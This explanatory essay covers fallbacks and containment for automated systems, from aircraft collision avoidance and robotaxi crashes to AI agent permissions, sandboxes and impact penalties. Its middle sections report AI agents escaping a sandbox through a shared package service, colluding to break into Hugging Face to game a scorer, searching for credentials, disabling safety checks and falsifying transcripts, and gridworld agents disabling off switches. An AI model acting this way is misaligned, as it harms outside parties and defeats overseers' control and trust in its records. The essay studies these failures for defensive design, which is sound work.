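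A weak fallback restricts the main controller even when nothing is wrong. If fog limits the view to 35 metres, the car with good brakes can drive at 72 km/h, but the car with weak brakes must keep to about 53. Incomplete knowledge of the fallback has a similar effect. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that the switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the recoverable region. If their proof that the fallback works covers only part of that region, the system has to switch at the edge of that part, and some of the takeovers will be false stops.

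### Taking control and giving it back

The US Air Force uses such a system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on its F-16 fighters, with a human pilot as the unverified controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and his plane fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled the plane out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

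Hobbs and colleagues report that the designers ranked three goals for this collision-avoidance system: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, and it would then prevent no collisions. So the designers made it wait to act until less than 1.5 seconds remained for a successful recovery. They took this figure from a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The system also stays inactive during landings and when equipment it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation sensor could cause it to roll the plane upside down and pull it into the ground.

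Designers must also choose when to return control to the original controller. An "unlatched" system does so as soon as the state is safe again, but it may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out the machinery. A "latched" system waits for a separate condition, such as a person's approval. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses a minimum time under the safe controller, so that the machine settles before the original controller takes over again. This time must be long enough to prevent rapid switching, but lengthening it also prolongs each false stop.

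### Blocking single actions

Shielding is an alternative to switching controllers. A shield checks each action the main controller proposes and blocks or changes only the unsafe ones, so the main controller keeps control. Suppose a car's controller outputs an acceleration of 3 m/s², but anything above 1 m/s² would make the state unrecoverable. A shield that picks the closest safe action would reduce this to 1 m/s², whereas a Simplex switch might trigger hard braking. Hobbs and colleagues note that such corrections give smoother control but usually take more computation.

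A shield still has to look ahead. If it checked only whether the next action would cause a collision, it would let the car approach the wall until no action could prevent a crash. The designers therefore have to make sure each permitted action leaves another safe action available at the next moment.

Claude Code's auto mode resembles a shield, since it blocks a command and lets the agent look for another way to do the task. But it cannot offer a shield's guarantee, because nobody has a formula for which states of a software project are recoverable. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends surrounding AI with simpler guards, but identifies a similar problem for physical machines. A guard for a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles, which is difficult without machine learning, so the guard may be no easier to verify than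 the system it protects.

Researchers still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it as the last layer of protection for vehicles and robots that use large AI models, with either a switch or a shield to intervene.

### When the fallback is too weak

A driving system can avoid every collision and still fail at its task. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) tested a safeguard against this in a simulator. The car had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget. The researchers made its planner issue faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint. Before each command took effect, a monitor predicted the next few steps. If any of them was unsafe or made the trip impossible to complete, a fallback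 controller kept the car in its lane and slowed it down.

Each method was tested on 108 trips. The car completed 44% of them with the faulty planner alone, 44% with a Simplex safeguard that checked only driving safety, and 73% with the new monitor. Predicting one or two steps ahead gave a success rate of 52% to 54%, predicting four steps ahead gave 72%, and predicting further ahead added almost nothing.

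In drives without faults, the four-step monitor wrongly rejected 8% of feasible commands, and the rate ranged from 1% to 11% across the other settings. These figures are not very reliable, because the success rates for the fault-free drives are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few drives per setting. The false rejection rate also fell to 2% at the longest look-ahead for no obvious reason.

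Thirty trips still failed under the new monitor. The fallback acted in all of them but could not prevent the failure, and 21 involved dense traffic, where slowing down in lane may not help much. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the remaining failures mainly reflect a weak fallback, not poor detection. That is a little too strong, because in nine of the 30 the monitor also detected the problem late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri did not test a better fallback, so the study cannot show how many trips one would have saved. The two weaknesses are hard to separate because a stronger fallback can recover from a later warning.

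### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but struck her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), it began moving again about a twentieth of a second later to pull over, and dragged her roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the manoeuvre was already under way. The taxi stopped only because its software detected a wheel slipping, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

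Cruise designed its car to either stay where it was or move out of traffic after a collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In the collision that led to the recall, the software misread the impact as a side impact and pulled the car over. Cruise estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation.

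The industry calls the end point of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman objects that the term is too strong, since it means only a stable stop that is supposed to reduce crash risk. In this case the car was safer where it had first stopped than where it was heading. It made the wrong choice because it relied on the same object tracking that had lost the pedestrian just before the impact, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. A fallback can repeat the original mistake if it depends on the part of the system that failed.

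Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision before moving. He suspects that Cruise chose otherwise partly because the public had criticized its cars for blocking traffic. If so, Cruise had set the fallback to avoid a common nuisance, and that choice made the injury in a rare accident worse.

### Asking a person

Waiting for a person works only if someone is free to answer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, another driverless taxi company, designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the number of requests created a backlog and the delays added to congestion. Some cars stopped in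 the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo suspended the service and has since given the cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross more decisively.

A remote team large enough for a normal day can fall behind quickly, because one event can make every car request help at once. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and usually get ten. If a power cut raises the number to 100, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes. The same event can also cut the cars' connection to the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage it describes knocked out mobile networks. Designers therefore have to decide what a car does when nobody answers.

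### Refusing and diverting requests

A chatbot can usually stop safely by refusing to answer. The user loses some help, but nothing is left moving or half-finished. Refusing a harmless request is still a nuisance, so Anthropic chose a different fallback for Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. At launch, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead whenever classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it had deliberately made the classifiers cautious.

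The diversion makes a false stop less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, and this justifies a lower threshold for stopping. It also resembles Simplex, except that nobody has verified that the weaker model is safe. Anthropic relies on the weaker model being less able to do serious harm, so the diversion protects only against harm that Fable 5 can do and the weaker model cannot.

Soon after Fable 5's release, Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which announced the model's return after a government-ordered withdrawal, reports that Opus 4.8, a weaker model, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. These extra false stops add little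 protection here unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request.

The diversion has its own settings, including which weaker model takes over. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to Opus 4.8, while those about biology and chemistry now go to Opus 5. The fallback is latched, meaning that the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger the diversion again if the flagged request is still in the conversation. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models. Companies that build their own software on the model must set up a fallback themselves, or a flagged request ends without an answer. The weaker model can also refuse. Because the classifiers check files and search results as well as messages, a document the user has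 never read can trigger the switch.

Anthropic at first had Fable 5 give less effective help with requests to develop advanced language models, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to this policy in the model's documentation. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and said it would visibly divert such requests to Opus 4.8. It explained that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false stops (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). But a user who doesn't know about the fallback may trust a deliberately weakened answer as the model's best work, and cannot report a false stop.

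### Undoing actions and closing unfinished tasks

Stopping an agent is harder than refusing a request because the agent may already have changed something. Suppose a company has an agent move 10,000 customer records to a new database, deleting each from the old one, and a monitor stops it after 6,000. Neither database is now complete, so any program that uses only one will fail to find some customers.

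If a company stops an AI agent partway through moving its records to a new database, it could restore the old database from a backup, finish the move with simpler software, or freeze both databases until an engineer has looked at them. Restoring the backup would lose any orders customers placed since the move began. Finishing the move would be a mistake if the agent had been corrupting the records. Freezing both databases is the most cautious choice but keeps customers waiting.

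Some actions can only be compensated for. A company can refund a payment, for example, but the recipient of a mistaken email will still have read it. The decision module's rule about recoverable states suggests an order for the steps of a database migration. The agent should copy all the records first, let a separate program compare the two databases, and delete the originals only at the end. A stop before the deletion then leaves the old database intact. The strictest check should come just before the first step that nobody can undo.

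During a shutdown, software should first block new actions and cancel scheduled ones, then deal with unfinished work. If the company starts by revoking every digital key, the clean-up program may lose access too, so it needs its own key. The company should not leave the clean-up to the agent, since the fault that led to the stop could also affect how the agent cleans up.

### Graded responses

A full stop is an expensive response to weak evidence. Like the offshore platforms with their several levels of shutdown, operators of AI agents can use milder responses first. Each adds settings that someone must choose:

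| Response | What happens | Settings it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The action goes ahead and software records it | What to record, who reads it and how soon |
| Slow down | The agent works at a limited rate | The maximum rate, and when to lift the limit |
| Ask | The action waits for a person | Who answers, how long to wait, and what to do if nobody answers |
| Restrict | The agent continues with fewer permissions, or a weaker model takes over | Which permissions to remove, and what restores them |
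| Stop | All work ends and the fallback takes over | How many agents to stop, what to do with unfinished work, and who approves a restart |

Slowing an agent down gives people time. If an engineer needs ten minutes to look into a warning, an agent that deletes 100 records a minute will have deleted 1,000 by then, but one limited to five a minute will have deleted only 50.

The cost rule can set the threshold for each response. Suppose a harmful action costs $1,000 and logging prevents none of that. Asking an engineer costs $5 each time and prevents 90% of harmful actions. Stopping prevents all of them but costs $50 if the action was harmless. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, the average costs are:

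- log: 1,000p
- ask: 5 + 100p
- stop: 50 × (1 − p)

Logging has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.6%, asking does from there to 30%, and stopping does above 30%. If asking were not an option, the operator would have to stop whenever p exceeded about 4.8%.

These thresholds depend on what share of harmful actions the engineer catches. If the engineer catches only half of them during a flood of warnings, asking is worthwhile only between 1% and about 8%. The system should then stop agents on weaker evidence than on a quiet day, but fixed thresholds would keep sending the engineer more questions.

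### When people depend on the system

Stopping becomes more harmful as people come to rely on a system. Axios points out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco at the time of the power cut. If that many cars stopped for the same reason, they could close much of a city's road network, even if each car behaved as its designers intended.

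In the cost rule, this dependence raises C_stop, so the operator may have no good reason to stop a plainly faulty system. The operator can prevent this by keeping a fallback that can take over enough of the work.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check 100 prescriptions an hour, and its pharmacists could check only 40 by hand. If the system starts to make dangerous mistakes, shutting it down completely leaves 60 patients an hour waiting for medicine. If the pharmacists take the 30 riskiest prescriptions and the system continues with the rest, nobody waits, but some of the remaining 70 may contain mistakes. The hospital could avoid this choice by employing more pharmacists than it normally needs, or by following the Boeing 777's rule and never giving the system more work than the fallback could handle. Both options reduce the savings from using the system.

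Stopping in stages also reduces the harm. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves so that they would not add to the traffic. This takes time, so it suits a system that is still safe enough to run for a while. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against relying mainly on recovery where a failure would be irreversible or gravely harm society. They suggest watching such systems for early warnings and near misses, so that people can intervene before the danger becomes critical.

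## Restricting what a system can reach

Restricting an agent's access limits the damage it can do even if nothing stops it, whereas a fallback limits damage only after something has stopped the agent. For example, an agent without a password for the payroll system cannot change anyone's pay. The drawback is that agents also need access to do useful work. An agent with no network connection, accounts or tools is almost harmless but also useless, and any access that lets it do useful work also lets it do harm.

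Isolation restricts where an agent's code runs and what it can connect to. The usual tool is a sandbox, a computing environment that holds the files the agent needs and blocks access to everything else. Network limits specify which addresses the sandbox may contact. Permissions restrict what the agent may do with what it can reach. For example, an account may let the agent read a database but not change it, and a credential (a password or digital key) may work for one service and expire after an hour. An approval gate holds an action until a person or a program approves it.

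The standard rule for all of these settings is "least privilege", which means granting only the access a task needs. The rule is easy to apply to a program that does the same job every night, but much harder to apply to an agent, because people use agents for work whose steps they cannot list in advance.

### The permissions of a coding agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to repair faults in its website. The agent must install packages (ready-made code that other people publish), read the site's logs to find out what went wrong, and deploy the corrected code to the live site. It needs at least five permissions:

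| Permission | What it also makes possible | What breaks without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run commands in a sandbox | Running any harmful code that gets into the sandbox | The agent cannot test its changes |
| Download packages | Installing malicious code, or sending data out over the same connection | Any repair that needs a new or updated package |
| Read the logs | Seeing customers' details and stray passwords, or following instructions that a stranger planted there | The agent has to guess the cause of a fault |
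| Change the shared code | Overwriting colleagues' work or weakening the tests | An engineer has to copy in every change |
| Deploy to the live site | Taking the site down, or sending a harmful change to every visitor | Repairs wait until an engineer is free |

Some of these permissions are more dangerous in combination. An agent that reads customers' details in the logs can leak them only if it can also send data out, and the package connection may let it do so. A company that reviews each permission separately could miss the risk.

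The company can narrow the agent's permissions. It could keep an internal copy of approved packages so that the agent never contacts outside sites, use a program to remove personal details from the logs, and let the agent deploy to only 1% of visitors at first. But the internal copy may lack a security update released that morning, and the removed details may include the oddly spelled surname that caused the fault. Someone also has to maintain these restrictions. Anthropic's engineers describe sandboxes as safe but laborious, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation.

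Withholding a permission can also lead an agent to look for another route. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent began searching the machine for other credentials after a login error. In another, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with the check turned off. Anthropic also describes an agent that could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Claude Code's automatic approval mode blocked that attempt.

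That mode's default settings cover much of the website example. The agent may read files and edit code within the project without any check. It may also install packages that the project already lists and send changes to its own working branch. Under its rules, the classifier should block deployments to live systems and searches for usable credentials, unless it finds an exception or clear authorisation from the user. With these defaults, the agent could do most of the repair but would probably have to ask before deploying it.

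### Whether people read what they approve

Before Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default safe but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. Approvals also take time, since an engineer who spent 15 seconds on each of 200 requests a day would spend 50 minutes on them.

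Most users seem to spend much less. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and in August 2026 it reported 97%. Harmful requests are rare, so even a careful reader would accept nearly all requests, and these rates don't prove that users are careless. A better test is whether people notice a dangerous request among harmless ones.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 planted commands. Partway through each paid tester's session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic mode blocked 89% of the planted commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They caught just six commands that the automatic mode's classifier would have let through, so adding their judgement would have raised the number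 of commands caught from 937 to 943.

The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful, but they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. An engineer responsible for a live website might do better. Still, the decline over a session is strong evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much.

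Users also switch the gate off. By June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks disabled. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that researchers would break something essential to security if a containment system hindered their work. A gate that requires approval too often can therefore leave a system less protected than one that requires it only for the riskiest steps.

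People seem to review larger decisions more carefully. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. Some of those plans may only need correcting, so the figure does not directly measure attention. But it supports asking the engineer in the website example for approval once, before the deployment, instead of at every command.

The automatic mode avoids fatigue but makes errors of its own. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and it missed 17% of real oversteps and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic concedes that the mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

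Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different kinds of work.

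### The intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the hacking test behind the Hugging Face intrusion with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It therefore relied heavily on isolation. Each agent ran in its own sandbox without direct internet access. OpenAI intended this to prevent uncontrolled connections, contact with prohibited addresses and network activity that nobody could trace to a particular model.

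The agents still needed packages, so OpenAI let them download copies from an internal service, the same precaution as in the website example. But the agents shared this service, so they could leave messages there for one another, and flaws in it gave them a way onto the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined how the agents behaved during six days at OpenAI. Two of the researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and that these agents looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer instead. Of the tens of thousands of agents in the test, about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn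 how the scorer worked. While the attack was growing, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board joined in, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task.

OpenAI's report shows several earlier opportunities to stop them:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training left messages in the package service, and some reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
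| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the internal network | Staff traced this to the hacking test but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The package service failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the known flaws and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion |
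| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool detected unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the test and linked its agents to the attack |

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish, and reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials. Wijk and colleagues found that activity had fallen sharply by 12 July, partly because many of the agents' runs had finished, so Hugging Face's defences were not the only reason the attack ended.

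In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity. According to the later report, however, the alert of 19 July concerned agents inside OpenAI's systems, and nobody at the company had yet connected them with Hugging Face. Staff made the connection the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. This was four days after Hugging Face's announcement and twelve days after the agents had reached the internet.

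The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, but the staff who received it let the test continue. Pausing an internal test takes some research time, while failing to stop one when necessary could harm people outside the company, so by the cost rule even fairly weak evidence would have justified a pause. The repair in early July was also too narrow. OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about but still let the agents use a shared service, and they found another way through it within days.

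OpenAI then blocked the test from running, removed the package service from that research environment and cut back outside connections, accepting that this would slow research. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack. It now requires high-risk code to run in stronger sandboxes, behind two independent layers of network controls, so that a single flaw should no longer be enough to allow an escape.

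OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, and it is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. This reverses the default from June, when the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The new rule will cause more false stops, but they should be tolerable in internal research.

OpenAI also uses software to check the models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what the agents had done, and the June alert shows that a warning does not guarantee that the misconduct will be stopped.

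### How often agents use an opening

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The harm from a security gap also depends on how readily the agent uses it. When OpenAI repeated the kind of test behind the July incident with the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT product, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.

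An agent that rarely oversteps can still be too unreliable to depend on. Suppose it has a 3% chance of overstepping at each opportunity, independent of the others. Over 100 opportunities, the chance that it oversteps at least once is about 95%.

A flaw in the sandbox can let a system reach things outside it. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw its model Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit such a flaw to read files outside the model's environment. Anthropic rated the incident as low in severity.

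People also grant access by mistake. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published a test of whether OpenAI's models could break into a simulated company network. According to its report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), experts had reviewed the network's security design and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, once in little more than five hours. But a setup error had given the model a head start by granting it extra access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, and no security team was defending the network.

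The error makes it harder to judge how the model would have done with only the access its testers intended. If specialists can grant too much access in a carefully planned test, ordinary companies will sometimes do so too. They should therefore check what an agent can actually reach, for example by trying forbidden actions from the agent's account, rather than rely on the settings they believe they chose.

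### Confinement as researchers saw it in 2017

Babcock and colleagues saw confinement as a way to test advanced AI systems while researchers worked on giving them better goals and a willingness to accept correction, but did not expect it to keep them safe permanently. They checked the security records of the main sandboxing products, and every one they looked at had had a critical flaw in the previous two years. They thought people could probably fix the flaws that a human could find, but doubted that any product would withstand an intelligence greater than ours.

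The July incident supports much of what Babcock and colleagues argued. It happened during testing, the use they had in mind for confinement, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Babcock and colleagues also recommended combining dissimilar barriers so that one flaw would not defeat them all, and OpenAI adopted a similar principle after the incident.

They were less accurate about motives, expecting an advanced AI to escape for reasons such as self-preservation or acquiring resources. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and some gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. So a company cannot assume that an agent with a narrow, harmless goal will stay inside its sandbox.

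Physically disconnecting the test from the internet would have protected Hugging Face if OpenAI had preloaded every package the agents needed. But Babcock and colleagues warned that disconnection would not protect the test's results or the monitoring from tampering. Tampering also occurred in July. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. The changes were small, but investigators rely on such records to find out what an agent has done.

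## Limits written into the objective

Restricting access does not change what an agent is trying to achieve. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get a test score, and the barriers around them were in the way. Designers who write a limit into the objective hope to remove the agent's reason to look for a way around it.

The simplest version of this idea is to give the machine a few built-in rules, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In March 2011 someone posted *Why not just write failsafe rules into the superintelligent machine?* on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. They observed that many people expect such rules to make the machine safe, and asked where to find the arguments against this.

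The first reply describes a hypothetical machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible, under a rule that it may make only 10,000 a day. The machine could delete the rule. It could also build a second machine without the rule, make giant paperclips that break up into millions of small ones, or spin the Earth so fast that a day lasts a fraction of a second. The last three options arguably follow the rule as written.

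### Constraints and targets

Other commenters traced the problem to the difference between a target and a constraint. The system searches for ways to achieve its target, and a constraint only rules out some of them. The system will discard a plan that misses the target, but nothing makes it discard one that gets around a constraint. One commenter compared two businessmen in a country that taxes half of all earnings. The first wants only money, so he looks for a legal tax shelter. The second also wants to pay his taxes, so he never looks for one.

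Several people objected that an agent's goal can include a limit. If the goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible within a fixed amount of time and energy, the agent gains nothing by exceeding those limits, because the extra digits do not count. Another commenter suggested giving the safeguard far more weight than making paperclips, much as a designer might rank a stop command above every other goal.

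The objection is sound, but someone still has to specify the limit. A machine that sincerely pursued "do not murder" could still freeze people alive to keep them from interfering, since that is not murder. In *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky argues that a powerful optimiser strains any stated criterion much as an intelligent attacker would. Anyone who expects a criterion to produce a certain result is assuming that no other action scores higher. He gives the example of a researcher who thought that rewarding an AI for compressing its sensory data would lead it to do science and create art. The AI could score much higher by setting up devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, because the key would let it compress seemingly random data to almost nothing.

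Some commenters still thought fail-safe rules were worth having. One compared them to a line in a cake recipe about what to do if the cake catches fire. Another doubted that builders skilled enough to create such a machine would get its limits badly wrong. Researchers have since proposed limits that do not require listing everything the machine must avoid.

### Impact penalties

Today's agents often do more than their users asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found that they made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. They also did so in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so an objective that rewarded only the finished task would have rewarded these runs too. The rate was highest when requests were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on clear tasks that contained some other trap.

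An impact penalty makes such changes costly to the agent:

score = task reward − λ × impact

Someone has to choose λ (lambda), the number that sets how much each unit of impact lowers the agent's score. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) adds that the task reward needs an upper bound, or the agent could accept any amount of impact for a large enough reward. Suppose the reward cannot exceed 1 and doing nothing scores 0. A plan with an impact above 1/λ then scores less than doing nothing, however well it performs the task.

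The next problem is to measure impact. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure it by how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. The designers pick a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. If Qᵢ is how well the agent could achieve goal i after an action, then

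impact = Σ |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(doing nothing)

Suppose a robot has three auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. It can reach its destination quickly by shoving a crate into a corner, where nobody can get it out. This lowers one of the three values to 1, so the impact is 9/30, or 0.3. Walking round the crate changes each value by only 0.5, so the impact is 0.05. The quick route earns a reward of 1 and the detour 0.9. If λ is the weight on the impact penalty, the scores are 1 − 0.3λ and 0.9 − 0.05λ. The robot shoves the crate when λ is below 0.4, walks round it when λ is between 0.4 and 18, and stays where it is when λ is higher.

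Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in gridworlds, which are simple simulations on a grid of squares. With a small λ, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. With λ above 1, it never reached its goal, because reaching it ended the simulation and made every auxiliary goal unattainable. Finishing therefore had an impact of 1 and a score of 1 − λ, which was negative. Between these extremes, the method worked well with as few as five random auxiliary goals.

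The designers also have to choose a baseline, the state of the world against which the agent measures its impact. A poor choice can create new problems:

| Baseline | What the agent compares with its action | What went wrong in the gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was at the beginning | The agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone |
| Inaction | The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back to be destroyed |
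| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the agent did nothing from now on | Nothing, in the full version of the method |

An agent with the full penalty passed all five tests, while an agent without a penalty passed two. The full penalty compared outcomes several steps ahead and counted gains in ability as well as losses. Agents whose penalty lacked either feature disabled their off switch in one test. With only a one-step comparison, the penalty for disabling the switch was too small, because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it a step later. When only losses counted, there was no penalty for avoiding shutdown, since staying on is not a loss of ability. But *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) notes that penalising gains also discourages desirable changes.

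Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does useful work. That is sensible for one agent in one setting, but the result may not hold for a more capable agent. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, analyse a similar penalty and show that it rules out every harmful action if

λ ≥ B/κ

Here B is the most that any action can gain over the safe default, and κ (kappa) is the smallest measured impact of any harmful action. In a gridworld, researchers can list every action and calculate both numbers. A more capable agent might find a harmful plan that gains ten times as much, or one with a tenth of the measured impact, and either would raise the λ needed to guarantee safety tenfold. Experiments on a weaker agent cannot reveal plans that only a stronger one would find. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*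 (2022), Turner's thesis, reports that the method scales to complex environments, but this does not remove the difficulty.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

Overman and Bayati's own solution is to let λ change as the agent works. They tested it on text adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. One language model rated how useful each available action was, and five weaker models rated it on matters such as harm and honesty. The penalty was the total difference between their ratings of that action and of the least harmful one. After each move, the software updated λ:

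new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss measures the avoidable violations in that move, α (alpha) is the violation rate that the designers will tolerate, and η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.05, one violation raises λ by 0.095 and each clean move lowers it by 0.005, so 19 clean moves cancel one violation.

In one game, averaged over ten runs of 100 moves, the results were:

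| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the least harmful action | 0% | 35.0 |

The rates stayed fairly close to their targets. The mildest penalty cut violations by about 40% with no visible loss of reward, but the strictest eliminated most of the agent's gain over always playing safe. Rewards varied a lot between runs, so small differences between them mean little.

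This method is suited to limiting poor performance, where the operator can observe the harm and tolerate some of it, but it is badly suited to preventing catastrophes, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. If the only possible harm is a catastrophe, no earlier move causes harm, so λ keeps falling until the catastrophe happens.

### Quantilizers

An agent with an impact penalty still searches for the highest-scoring action, which may be harmful in a way the penalty fails to measure. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed making the search less extreme. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her "quantilizer" starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks the actions by expected score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. With q = 1 it imitates the trusted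 distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very probably fine, but someone searching as hard as possible for an extreme apple might end up choosing only among bad ones.

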